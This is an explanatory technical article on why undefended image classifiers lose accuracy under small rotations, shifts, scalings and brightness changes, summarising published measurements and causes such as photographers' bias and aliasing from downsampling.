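# Why undefended image classifiers fail under small rotations, scalings and other simple transformations, and when certified defences are needed

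## What does it mean for a classifier to fail under a simple transformation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that training adjusts using labelled pictures. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly in a test set held back from training.

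A classifier that labels ordinary photographs well can still switch to a wrong answer after a rotation of a few degrees, a shift of a few pixels, or a modest change in size or brightness, even though a person would see the same object. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) credit Fawzi and Frossard with first reporting the effect for small rotations and shifts, in 2015. The effect matters in practice because real objects are rarely upright and in the middle of the frame. The eventual application in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, is a network that has to find the runway while an aircraft lands.

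### Classifiers, test pictures and transformations

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one brightness value, or three in a colour picture (red, green and blue), scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Given a picture x, the classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score, written h(x). The answer is correct when the true label scores higher than all the others. The margin may be small, so a change to the picture that moves the scores only slightly can give another label the highest score.

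Most of the research uses the same three public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, which researchers first resize to a standard size, such as 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) defines a transformation as a function φ(x, α) that takes a picture x and a setting α and returns the altered picture. For a rotation, α is an angle; for scaling, it is a ratio; for a shift, it is a pair of distances. A transformation is semantic if it doesn't change the correct label (a car turned by 10 degrees is still a car), and geometric if it also moves pixels. Changing the brightness is the standard example of a semantic transformation that moves no pixels,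 since it adds the same constant to every pixel.

We define failure over a range S of permitted settings, for example all angles from −30 to +30 degrees. The classifier fails on a picture x with true label y if h(φ(x, α)) differs from y for at least one α in S, even if the classifier is right at every other setting.

Choosing S takes judgement, because a wide enough range of transformations can change what a picture shows. A handwritten 6 turned upside down, for example, is a 9. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the picture's width, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on their ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues allow rotations of up to 50 degrees on MNIST. These sets are small in the sense that a rotation has only one adjustable number, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

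### How a computer rotates a picture

Software transforms an image by working backwards from the output. For each output pixel, it computes the corresponding point in the original image and reads the value there. Moving each original pixel to its new position works badly because most of the new positions fall between grid points, and some grid points receive no value.

Let (i, j) be the position of an output pixel, (c₁, c₂) the centre of the picture and θ the angle. The source position (u, v) is

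u = c₁ + (i − c₁) cos θ + (j − c₂) sin θ

v = c₂ − (i − c₁) sin θ + (j − c₂) cos θ

These two lines write out the inverse rotation matrix. They subtract the centre, rotate by the angle in the opposite direction, and add the centre back.

Usually u and v are not whole numbers, so the original has no pixel exactly there. The common remedy is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four pixels around the point. Write u as a whole number m plus a fraction a, and v as a whole number n plus a fraction b. The new value is then

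(1 − a)(1 − b) · x(m, n) + (1 − a) b · x(m, n+1) + a (1 − b) · x(m+1, n) + a b · x(m+1, n+1)

The four weights add up to 1, and the nearest pixel gets the largest.

Rotating a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels by 10 degrees can change one pixel by almost half of the range from black to white. If pixels are counted from 0 to 31, the centre is at (15.5, 15.5), and the output pixel at (25, 12) is offset from it by 9.5 along one axis and −3.5 along the other. With cos 10° = 0.985 and sin 10° = 0.174, the formulas put its source at about (24.25, 10.40), which is 1.8 pixels away. The source's four neighbours are (24, 10), (24, 11), (25, 10) and (25, 11), with weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. If their values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the new pixel gets 0.58. If the original value at (25, 12) was 0.1, because a dark object began there, the rotation has raised it by 0.48.

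The corners need a separate rule. For the output pixel at (0, 0), the same formulas give a source at about (−2.5, 2.9), which is outside the picture. Engstrom and colleagues fill such pixels with black. They also tried filling them with a mirror image of what lies inside the border, and found that a model trained with one kind of filling lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with the other. Li and colleagues blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture before the classifier receives it, so the filling makes no difference. The choice of centre also varies. Li and colleagues put it at (width − 1)/2, and Cohen and colleagues at width/2. A reported accuracy "under rotation" therefore applies to the particular rotation procedure used.

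Interpolation also means that rotating an image twice by 15 degrees does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 30, as Li and colleagues point out, because neighbouring pixels are averaged twice. The visible difference is slight, but it rules out the simplest way of proving anything about rotations.

Scaling works the same way, with a simpler formula. To scale a picture by a ratio s, the source of the output pixel at (i, j) is (c₁ + (i − c₁)/s, c₂ + (j − c₂)/s), followed by the same interpolation. With s = 0.7 on the 32-pixel picture, the source of a pixel in column 26 is at column 30.5, just inside the original, and the source of a pixel in column 27 is at column 31.9, just outside it. The shrunken picture therefore has a black border five pixels wide. When s is above 1, there is no border, and the outer part of the original is cut off. For a shift, the source is the output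 position minus the shift. For a shear, which slants the picture, the source is (i − m·j, j), where m is the amount of slant and positions are measured from the centre.

### Why a small rotation is a large change in pixels

Most research on robustness deals with a different kind of change, in which an adversary leaves every pixel in place and slightly alters its value. Researchers measure the distance between the original and altered pictures with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual guarantee covers every picture within some small distance ε of the original.

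Such a distance works well for noise but very badly for movement. If a 32 × 32 greyscale picture with a black left half and a white right half is moved one pixel to the right, one pixel in each of the 32 rows changes from 1 to 0 where the halves meet, and nothing else changes. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √32, or about 5.7. Faint noise that alters all 1,024 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.03 and an ℓ2 distance of 1.0. By either measure, the noisy picture is much nearer to the original than the shifted one, though few people would notice the shift.

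Rotation does the same to any edge away from the centre. Near the side of a picture 32 pixels wide, a turn of 4 degrees moves the contents by about one pixel. In a picture 224 pixels wide, half a degree is enough. The distance between the rotated picture and the original also depends on what the picture shows, and is much larger for a chessboard than for a blank wall.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that two pictures can look alike without being close in such a norm, although any two that are close do look alike. A guarantee against small pixel noise therefore does not cover these transformations, because the rotated picture lies outside the guaranteed region. Enlarging the region would not help. An ℓ∞ guarantee would need ε = 1 to include the shifted edge, and every possible picture lies within that distance of a black-and-white one. A classifier that kept its answer throughout that region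 would have to give every picture the same label.

Pixel noise and geometric transformations also produce sets of images with different shapes. A limit on pixel noise lets each pixel range between two fixed values, so the set has a simple formula. The rotated versions of one picture form a thin curve through the space of all pictures. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that geometric transformations do not supply the linear constraints on pixels that standard verification software takes as input.

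### Counting correct answers

For a fixed range S, researchers can report several accuracies for the same classifier, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Five appear throughout the literature, under different names.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Some papers call it benign or natural accuracy.
- Single-draw accuracy is the share it labels correctly after one random transformation per picture.
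- Worst-of-k accuracy is the share it labels correctly under all of k random transformations, tried one after another on each picture.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share for which a given attack finds no error. The attack may be k random draws, a search over a grid of settings, or something more elaborate.
- Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is also a proof that the label stays the same over all of S.

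The sixth quantity, true worst-case accuracy, is the one we want to know. It is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right at every setting in S. We normally can't measure it by testing every setting, because an interval contains infinitely many angles. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, since there are finitely many and a computer can try them all. Engstrom and colleagues search a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which gives 775 combinations per picture, but the angles between grid points remain untested.

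Two of the five accuracies enclose the unknown one. Suppose a picture counts towards certified accuracy. Then the classifier is right at every setting in S, so the picture also counts towards the true worst case. Suppose next that a picture counts towards the true worst case. An attack can only try settings in S, and the classifier is right at all of them, so the attack finds no error and the picture counts towards empirical robust accuracy as well. Each group of pictures lies inside the next, and therefore

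certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

On MNIST with rotations of up to 50 degrees, for instance, Li and colleagues certified their own classifier on 97.4% of test pictures, and their strongest attack left 98.2% correctly classified. The true share of those pictures that the classifier gets right under every rotation in that range lies between the two figures. Their proofs rely on random sampling, so the lower figure carries a chance of error, which they set at 0.1%.

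The ordering holds only for the same classifier, pictures, range and recipe for the transformation, so one model's certified accuracy can exceed another's empirical accuracy. Single-draw accuracy can also exceed clean accuracy. An ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures labelled 66.0% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 68.6% of randomly transformed ones. Empirical robust accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed clean accuracy only if the attack also tries the unaltered picture.

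The phrase "random attack" has two meanings in this literature. In the tables of Engstrom and colleagues, the random column refers to a single random choice of angle and shift, and worst-of-10 is a separate entry. Li and colleagues use "Random Attack" for 100 random draws per picture, and count the picture as lost if the classifier gets any of them wrong. If 5% of the permitted angles fool the classifier on a given picture, one draw finds an error 5% of the time, ten independent draws do so about 40% of the time, and 100 draws more than 99% of the time. Two papers could therefore test the same model over the same range and correctly report very different accuracies "under random attack".

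### What "undefended" means

Li and colleagues compare their classifiers with "vanilla" or undefended models, which have the same network designs but were trained only for high accuracy on clean pictures. They report no certified accuracy for the undefended models because their method of proof applies only to classifiers built for it. All their robustness figures for those models are therefore empirical, and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

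Undefended models are often trained on altered pictures as well as the originals. Engstrom and colleagues note that standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops, which use a slightly different part of the picture each time. Ordinary practice also flips pictures left to right at random. These changes are meant to raise clean accuracy, but a random crop also works much like a random shift. An undefended model from either collection has therefore usually been trained on shifted pictures but not on rotated ones. To isolate the effect of the crops, Engstrom and colleagues trained additional models without them.

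## How much accuracy do undefended classifiers lose?

The first broad measurements come from Engstrom and colleagues, who ran their experiments in 2017 and published them in 2019. Fawzi and Frossard had already compared network designs by searching for the smallest transformation that fools each network. Engstrom and colleagues instead fixed the range, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, and counted the test pictures that a standard network still classified correctly.

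The networks tested were ordinary for the time. The MNIST network was a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every part of the picture. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were residual networks (ResNets), which are deeper convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers. The ImageNet network, ResNet-50, is still commonly used for comparison, including in most of the later measurements.

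### Rotations and shifts in 2017

The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the standard networks labelled correctly. The "every" rows come from the grid search.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Every rotation and shift on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
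| One random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Every rotation on the grid | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| One random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Every shift on the grid | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |

A single rotation and shift, chosen at random rather than by an attacker, lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points, the ImageNet network's by 13 and the MNIST network's by 5. Anyone who photographed objects at careless angles, spread evenly over the same range, could expect a roughly similar loss.

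Accuracy is far lower under the grid search, because a picture counts as misclassified if the network gets it wrong under any of the 775 combinations. On CIFAR-10, the network classifies hardly any pictures correctly under every combination. The MNIST result is perhaps the most surprising. The network is nearly perfect on unaltered digits and correct on 94% of random transformations, but the search finds a combination that causes an error for almost three in four digits.

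The transformed pictures were still recognisable. Networks of the same design that were trained on rotated and shifted pictures correctly labelled 99% of the MNIST digits and 91% of the CIFAR-10 pictures after one random transformation.

The errors cluster on particular pictures. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly after each random transformation, less than 1% of the pictures (0.61¹⁰) would be classified correctly in all of ten independent draws. The measured figure is 20%. On ImageNet the same calculation gives 1%, and the measured figure is 48%. So some pictures are classified correctly at nearly every setting in the range, while others are misclassified at many. Engstrom and colleagues also counted the grid points at which each picture is misclassified. Most pictures fail at only a few, but about a tenth of the MNIST digits that the network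 labels correctly when unaltered fail at a fifth of the grid points or more.

Rotation does more damage than shifting on all three datasets. The gap is widest on CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls by 68 points under the search over angles alone and by 26 under the search over shifts alone. On MNIST, the rotation search lowers accuracy by 28 points and the shift search by about 10. Even if no digit failed both searches, these losses would total only 38 points, but the joint search lowers accuracy by 73. At least 35 in every 100 digits are therefore classified correctly under every rotation and every shift on the grid when these are applied separately, but misclassified under some combination of the two, so testing one kind of transformation at a time would miss these failures.

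Part of the resistance to shifts comes from the random crops in ordinary training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without the crops, accuracy under the shift search fell from 66.2% to 46.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.4% to 45.2% on ImageNet. Under the joint search, accuracy was 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy also fell, by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, so some of the difference comes from a generally weaker network.

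### Does the network fail because part of the picture is missing?

A rotation or shift pushes some of the picture out of the frame, so a network could fail merely because the part needed to classify the picture is gone. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put each CIFAR-10 and ImageNet picture on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture in view after every transformation in the range. They also trained new networks on the padded pictures, so these networks had already seen black borders in training.

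The losses remained even with the whole picture in view. On CIFAR-10, the new standard network correctly labelled 91.8% of unaltered pictures, 70.2% after one random rotation and shift, and 6.6% under the grid search. On ImageNet, the three figures were 73.6%, 46.6% and 15.4%. The ImageNet network did worse than the earlier network had done with parts of the picture cut off. The size of that difference doesn't mean much because the networks are different, but missing content can't be the main cause of the failures.

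Under shifts alone, though, the CIFAR-10 network did better on the black canvas, with 83.4% accuracy compared with 66.2% without it. This gain probably comes from the random crops used in training rather than from preserving content, because networks trained without them scored almost the same with and without the canvas (47.9% and 46.1%). A random crop of a padded picture loses little of the picture and is close to a pure shift, so it prepares the network better for the test. Random crops don't mimic the effect of rotation, and the canvas didn't improve accuracy there. The rotation search left 12.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correct on the canvas and 24.7% without it.

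The published comparison leaves out MNIST, whose digits already lie on a black background with a margin around them.

### Scaling, brightness and combinations

Li and colleagues tested scaling, which Engstrom and colleagues did not, as well as brightness, contrast and blur. Their undefended networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and they used 500 test pictures from each collection. Their random attack draws 100 transformations per picture, and a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies all 100 versions correctly. The results are therefore comparable with the grid rows of the previous table, not the single-draw rows.

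The next table gives the percentage of pictures that survived the attack, with the permitted range in either direction in brackets. A brightness range of 40% means that the attack may add any constant from −0.4 to 0.4 to all pixel values, and a contrast range of 40% means that it may multiply them by anything from 0.6 to 1.4.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 88.6 | 74.4 |
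| Rotation | 12.2 (50°) | 21.6 (30°) | 40.0 (30°) |
| Scaling | 90.2 (30%) | 51.6 (30%) | 50.0 (30%) |
| Brightness | 96.6 (50%) | 44.4 (40%) | 19.6 (40%) |
| Contrast and brightness | 94.6 (50%, 50%) | 21.0 (40%, 40%) | 1.2 (40%, 40%) |
| Rotation and brightness | 11.0 (50°, 20%) | 13.0 (30°, 20%) | 22.4 (30°, 20%) |
| Scaling and brightness | 24.8 (50%, 50%) | 17.4 (30%, 30%) | 16.0 (30%, 30%) |

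The rotation results agree well with the older ones. For rotations within 30 degrees, Engstrom and colleagues found accuracies of 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.0% on ImageNet, using a grid of angles. With 500 pictures, a result near 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so most of the difference between the older and newer results could be chance. Two groups using different networks and searches both found that undefended networks lose about three quarters of their correct answers on CIFAR-10 and over two fifths on ImageNet.

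Accuracy depends heavily on how wide the range of rotations is. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also tried rotations within 10 degrees, and 65.6% of the pictures were still classified correctly, three times as many as within 30 degrees. The MNIST network's 12.2% is far below the 71.0% of Engstrom and colleagues, but it covers rotations within 50 degrees instead of 30.

Scaling within 30% means shrinking the picture to as little as 0.7 of its size or enlarging it to as much as 1.3 times its size. The MNIST network loses only 8 points of accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 network loses 37 and the ImageNet network 24. The last two losses are large, but smaller than the same networks' losses under rotation within 30 degrees.

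Li and colleagues report that the undefended network does better than their defended ones under rotation and scaling on ImageNet, whereas in almost all their other settings the defended networks are far more accurate under attack. They explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to attack even an undefended ImageNet model, and that the defended networks have lower clean accuracy, which they give up in exchange for their guarantee. The second explanation seems to account for more of the result. The undefended network still loses 34 points to rotation and 24 to scaling from its clean accuracy of 74.4%, while the defended networks keep only 37.8% and 37.4% under the same two attacks. The exception disappears once the attack may also change the brightness by 20% or 30%, which lowers the undefended network's accuracy to 22.4% with rotation and 16.0% with scaling.

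Changing brightness alone does more damage on ImageNet than either, cutting accuracy to 19.6% under the random attack. (This figure comes from the paper's main results table. The running text gives 21.8%, but the table is more reliable because a more detailed table also gives 19.6% for the random attack and lists 21.8% for a different one.) When contrast is changed too, accuracy falls to 1.2%, or 6 out of 500 pictures.

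The brightness attacks can produce images that no ordinary image file can store, because Li and colleagues add the constant without clipping the result to the permitted scale. A pixel at 0.8 can rise to 1.2, for example, whereas a real camera would record it as plain white. The range also allows large changes, up to 40% of the way from black to white. Widening it to 50% lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy from 18.4% to 5.2% under the strongest attack Li and colleagues used.

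Li and colleagues also tested the same undefended networks on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two public collections of test pictures that other researchers had altered in about 20 ways, such as fog, blur and compression. Each picture has one fixed alteration of each kind, with no search for the worst setting. At the highest severity, the networks correctly labelled 82.4% of the brightened CIFAR-10 pictures and 56.8% of the brightened ImageNet pictures. With altered contrast, they correctly labelled only 23.8% and 4.2%, but Li and colleagues found the brightness and contrast pictures so badly altered that people also struggle to tell them apart. The networks averaged 53.9% and 18.3% over all the alterations. So an undefended ImageNet network can handle one strong brightening fairly well, and the very low scores in the table come from searching a wide range of settings for the worst case.

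Some of their other ranges are too wide to be small changes. The MNIST network scored 0.0% under shifts of up to 8 pixels in a picture 28 pixels wide, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 4.4% under shifts of up to 20 pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide, with mirrored content filling the gap. Engstrom and colleagues shifted pictures by at most 3 pixels. ImageNet networks tolerate shifts better, since 46.6% of the pictures were still classified correctly under shifts of up to 100 pixels out of 224. Under blurring with a radius of up to 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 6 on the other two datasets, the networks classified between 3% and 12% of pictures correctly.

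Li and colleagues also combined rotation and brightness changes with pixel noise limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.05. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, noise of that size changes each value by 0.0009, less than a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels. Adding it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 13.0% to 0.8%, and the ImageNet network's from 22.4% to 17.6%. The attack uses the network's own gradients to work out which change to each pixel does the most harm, so such noise would hardly ever arise by chance.

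The number of random draws affects the measured accuracy more for some transformations than for others. For rotation on ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy is down to 47.8% after 10 draws, and it drops only 1.4 points between 50 and 100 draws. For contrast and brightness together, it falls from 20.8% after 10 draws to 1.2% after 100. A combination has more possible settings, so a test with few draws is more likely to overstate the network's robustness.

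### Newer and larger networks

Networks have grown since ResNets appeared in 2015 and 2016, and some now learn from billions of images. Many researchers expected that such varied training data would teach a network to ignore small movements without any special measures. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation* by shifting images by a single pixel, which is about the mildest transformation there is.

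They resized each ImageNet picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 window from it, and moved the window. Each move removes a strip of the scene on one side and adds a new strip on the other, as when a camera turns very slightly, with no black padding or interpolation. They chose 1,000 pictures in which the object stays in view wherever the window lies.

Unlike the accuracies above, their measure is how often the predicted label changed, including from one wrong label to another. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose predicted label changed under the worst permitted shift, alongside clean accuracy.

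| Network | Clean accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 13.6 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| open-CLIP | 69.3 | 14.6 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from 2022. The table includes a small and a large version, both trained on ImageNet with labels. Open-CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from about two billion pairs. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of pictures without labels. Shifman and Weiss obtained open-CLIP's predictions by comparing each picture with its nearest labelled neighbours, but used a trained final layer for the other networks, so open-CLIP's row is less comparable than the rest.

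The best of these networks change their answers about half as often as ResNet-50 does, but it is much less clear that the amount of training data is the reason. ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet alone, was at least as stable as DINOv2 (the difference at one pixel is about nine images in a thousand), and open-CLIP, trained on two billion pairs, was no more stable than ResNet-50. Stability follows clean accuracy more closely. This is partly expected, because a small change to an image is enough to alter a low-confidence prediction.

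Random shifts do less harm. A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label for 5.5% of the pictures and DINOv2's for 2.4%. Random shifts of up to nine pixels raised those figures to only 8.4% and 4.1%, so most of the label changes already occur with a one-pixel shift.

These numbers give a rough lower bound on accuracy, because a classifier can lose a correct answer only if its predicted label changes. In the worst case for shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 still classifies at least about 68% of images correctly (84.1 − 15.8), and ResNet-50 at least 46%. The true figures are likely to be higher, because many of the labels that changed were already wrong.

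Shifman and Weiss are better known for finding that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of pictures in networks such as open-CLIP and DINOv2. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes before choosing a label. For each picture, Shifman and Weiss found the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same category, then shifted the original by one pixel and searched again. In the worst case, the most similar picture changed for 43% of pictures with open-CLIP and 38% with DINOv2. Since every candidate belongs to the same category, a change doesn't necessarily mean a wrong label. The result matters most for the many systems that use representations directly, for instance to search for similar pictures.

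By this measure, the least steady network in the study was an ordinary vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to one another. Its nearest neighbour changed for 63% of the pictures, compared with 54% for ResNet-50 and 34% for ConvNeXt-L. DINOv2, a more heavily trained vision transformer, was steadier, so heavier training seems to have helped within that family.

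Average losses over shifts look smaller still, even for old networks. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested VGG-16, a 2014 convolutional network, on 160 ImageNet categories. They shifted the images by up to 50 pixels, tiling copies of each image so that no black border appeared, and found an average relative loss of 0.09.

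The most recent figures for rotation and scale come from a July 2026 preprint by Jiao, Chen and colleagues. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* tested every network on the same transformed set of ImageNet test pictures. Its ResNet-50 has the same design as the one from 2017 but better clean accuracy.

| Network | Unaltered | Shifted | Rotated | Scaled | Affine warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
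| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 72.6 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 80.0 |

ConvNeXt-B, the newer design, loses less accuracy than ResNet-50 under rotation (8 points versus 13) and shifts (6 versus 8). It loses slightly more under scaling (4.9 points versus 4.5) and under affine warps, which combine changes such as stretching, slanting and turning. ConvNeXt-B's higher accuracy on scaled images therefore comes entirely from its higher accuracy on unaltered images.

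These figures deserve some caution because the preprint still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to insert the name of a metric once someone has verified it. It also leaves the angles and scales to a supplement, so the main text is enough to compare the two networks with each other, but not with the 2017 rotation results. The preprint claims that vision transformers are more robust to geometric transformations, but the table it cites has no column for rotation, shift or scale. The table does include ObjectNet, a collection of photographs in which the pose, setting and appearance of objects vary widely. An ordinary vision transformer scored 81.4% on ImageNet and 36.1% on ObjectNet. The unusual orientations and settings presumably both contribute to the drop, and the score doesn't separate their effects.

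These three recent studies show smaller losses from shifts in the best networks, and smaller losses from a single rotation in one of them. It is harder to tell how much the worst case has improved, because none of the studies repeats the 2017 grid search over rotations and scales, or the 100 draws of Li and colleagues, on a newer network. In the 2017 ImageNet network, one random rotation lowered accuracy by 8 points and a search over angles lowered it by 31, so ConvNeXt-B, which loses 8 points to a single rotation, could lose far more under a search. The studies also do not cover the general multimodal models that now answer questions about pictures.

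## Why do small rotations and scalings change the prediction?

Rotating a picture changes the object's orientation, moves its parts to different places on the pixel grid, blurs some detail through interpolation, and adds black corners. There is evidence that each of these effects can change a network's prediction, though researchers have studied shifts much more closely than rotation or scaling.

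### Training photographs show objects at typical positions and sizes

People usually photograph dogs with the camera level and the dog centred. If the training set has no dogs tilted by 20 degrees or shown at half the usual size, the network can get a perfect training score regardless of how it classifies such images.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) measured this "photographers' bias" in ImageNet. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the Tibetan terrier category and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face. Positions and sizes were strongly biased in the other categories too. They didn't measure angles, so the idea that photographs also favour upright objects is plausible but rests on everyday experience.

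One experiment tested whether the bias matters by shrinking test pictures, placing them on a black background and then moving or enlarging them by a single pixel. The predicted label changed about 10% of the time when the picture nearly filled the frame. In the newer networks, it changed about 30% of the time when the picture was about 100 pixels across in a frame of 224 or more.

The black surround might have caused this, so Azulay and Weiss also tested ordinary crops. They scored how typical each of 1,000 pictures was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Networks also tend to be less confident about unusual pictures, so they checked whether one network's confidence in a picture predicted how stable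 other networks were on it. It did, but apparently less well than resemblance to the training pictures did, so low confidence is probably only part of the explanation.

Evidence suggests that random crops do not teach a network a general tolerance of shifts. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss trained one network on shrunken images placed at random on a black background, and another on enlarged and cropped images. Each network became more stable mainly for the kind of image and range of sizes it was trained on.

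### Downsampling keeps different pixels after a shift

A calculation is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, and invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. A classifier's label should be invariant to small shifts, and convolution seems to offer an easy way to achieve this. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the layer's output. If the network then averages each filter's output over all positions (global average pooling), the result is invariant to shifts, apart from effects at the borders.

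Downsampling makes most convolutional networks sensitive to small shifts. To save computation, some layers keep only every second value in each direction. For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping the first and third gives 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel, with the last value wrapping round to the front, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and keeping the same positions gives 1, 1. The striped row has become all black in one case and all white in the other, and later averaging cannot undo the difference.

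This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the coarser grid appears as a different, coarser pattern. According to the sampling theorem, a grid needs more than two samples for each repetition of the finest pattern it represents. The stripes repeat every two pixels, so the downsampled row has only one sample per repetition. The standard remedy is to blur the row before downsampling. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns both versions of the row into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and downsampling either one gives 0.5, 0.5. The stripes are lost, but the result no longer depends on the shift.

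Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured shift equivariance layer by layer in a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10, using shifts that wrap round so that nothing enters or leaves the picture. Every layer before the first downsampling step was exactly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further downsampling step doubled that number. After five steps, it was 32 pixels, the full width of the picture. By the same reasoning, Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance in InceptionResNetV2, a larger network, for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

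Aliasing also matters for rotation and scaling, because both act on any small region of the image almost like a shift. The size and direction of the shift vary across the image, so each region moves differently relative to the downsampling grid.

To fix this, Zhang inserted a small blur before most of the downsampling steps and retrained the network. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two randomly shifted versions of the same picture received the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%, and accuracy rose by almost one percentage point. He also tested short clips in which a picture gradually turns, moves or changes size, and counted how often the label changed from one frame to the next.

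| Change in the clip | Standard ResNet-50 | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Rotation | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Scaling | 11.3% | 9.5% |

Zhang's blur removed about a sixth of the label changes under rotation and scaling, and less than a quarter of those under shifts. Either aliasing is a fairly small cause of these changes, or the blur leaves much of the aliasing in place.

Later work found that a good deal of aliasing remains. In a revision of their paper, Azulay and Weiss used the shrunken pictures to test networks with Zhang's blur, and a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They blame the nonlinear steps between convolutions, which can put back the fine detail that the blur removed. In their example, blurring and downsampling a single bright pixel gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the pixel is first moved one place, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8,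 so global averaging would give the same answer. But if the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), which covers hundreds of trained networks, also links many failures of equivariance to aliasing in such nonlinear steps.

The cleanest evidence comes from a network without any downsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and its output didn't change when they moved a picture around on a black background, even at sizes absent from its training. A similar network with downsampling was no more accurate, at about 80%, and its output changed when the picture moved. Invariance to shifts doesn't make the answer correct, because a network can give a shrunken dog the same wrong label wherever the dog appears.

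On ImageNet, where avoiding downsampling takes too much computation, the best evidence comes from AFC, a network whose output stays exactly the same under shifts that wrap round. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC and ConvNeXt-T on the same realistic shifts. The worst one-pixel shift changed AFC's label for 2.7% of pictures and ConvNeXt-T's for 10.2%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures rose to 12.3% for AFC and 24.8% for ConvNeXt-T. AFC's remaining changes must come from the strips of scene that enter and leave at the edges, since the rest of each shift has no effect on it. If the two networks are otherwise comparable, aliasing accounts for most of ConvNeXt-T's label changes at one pixel and about half for shifts of up to nine pixels.

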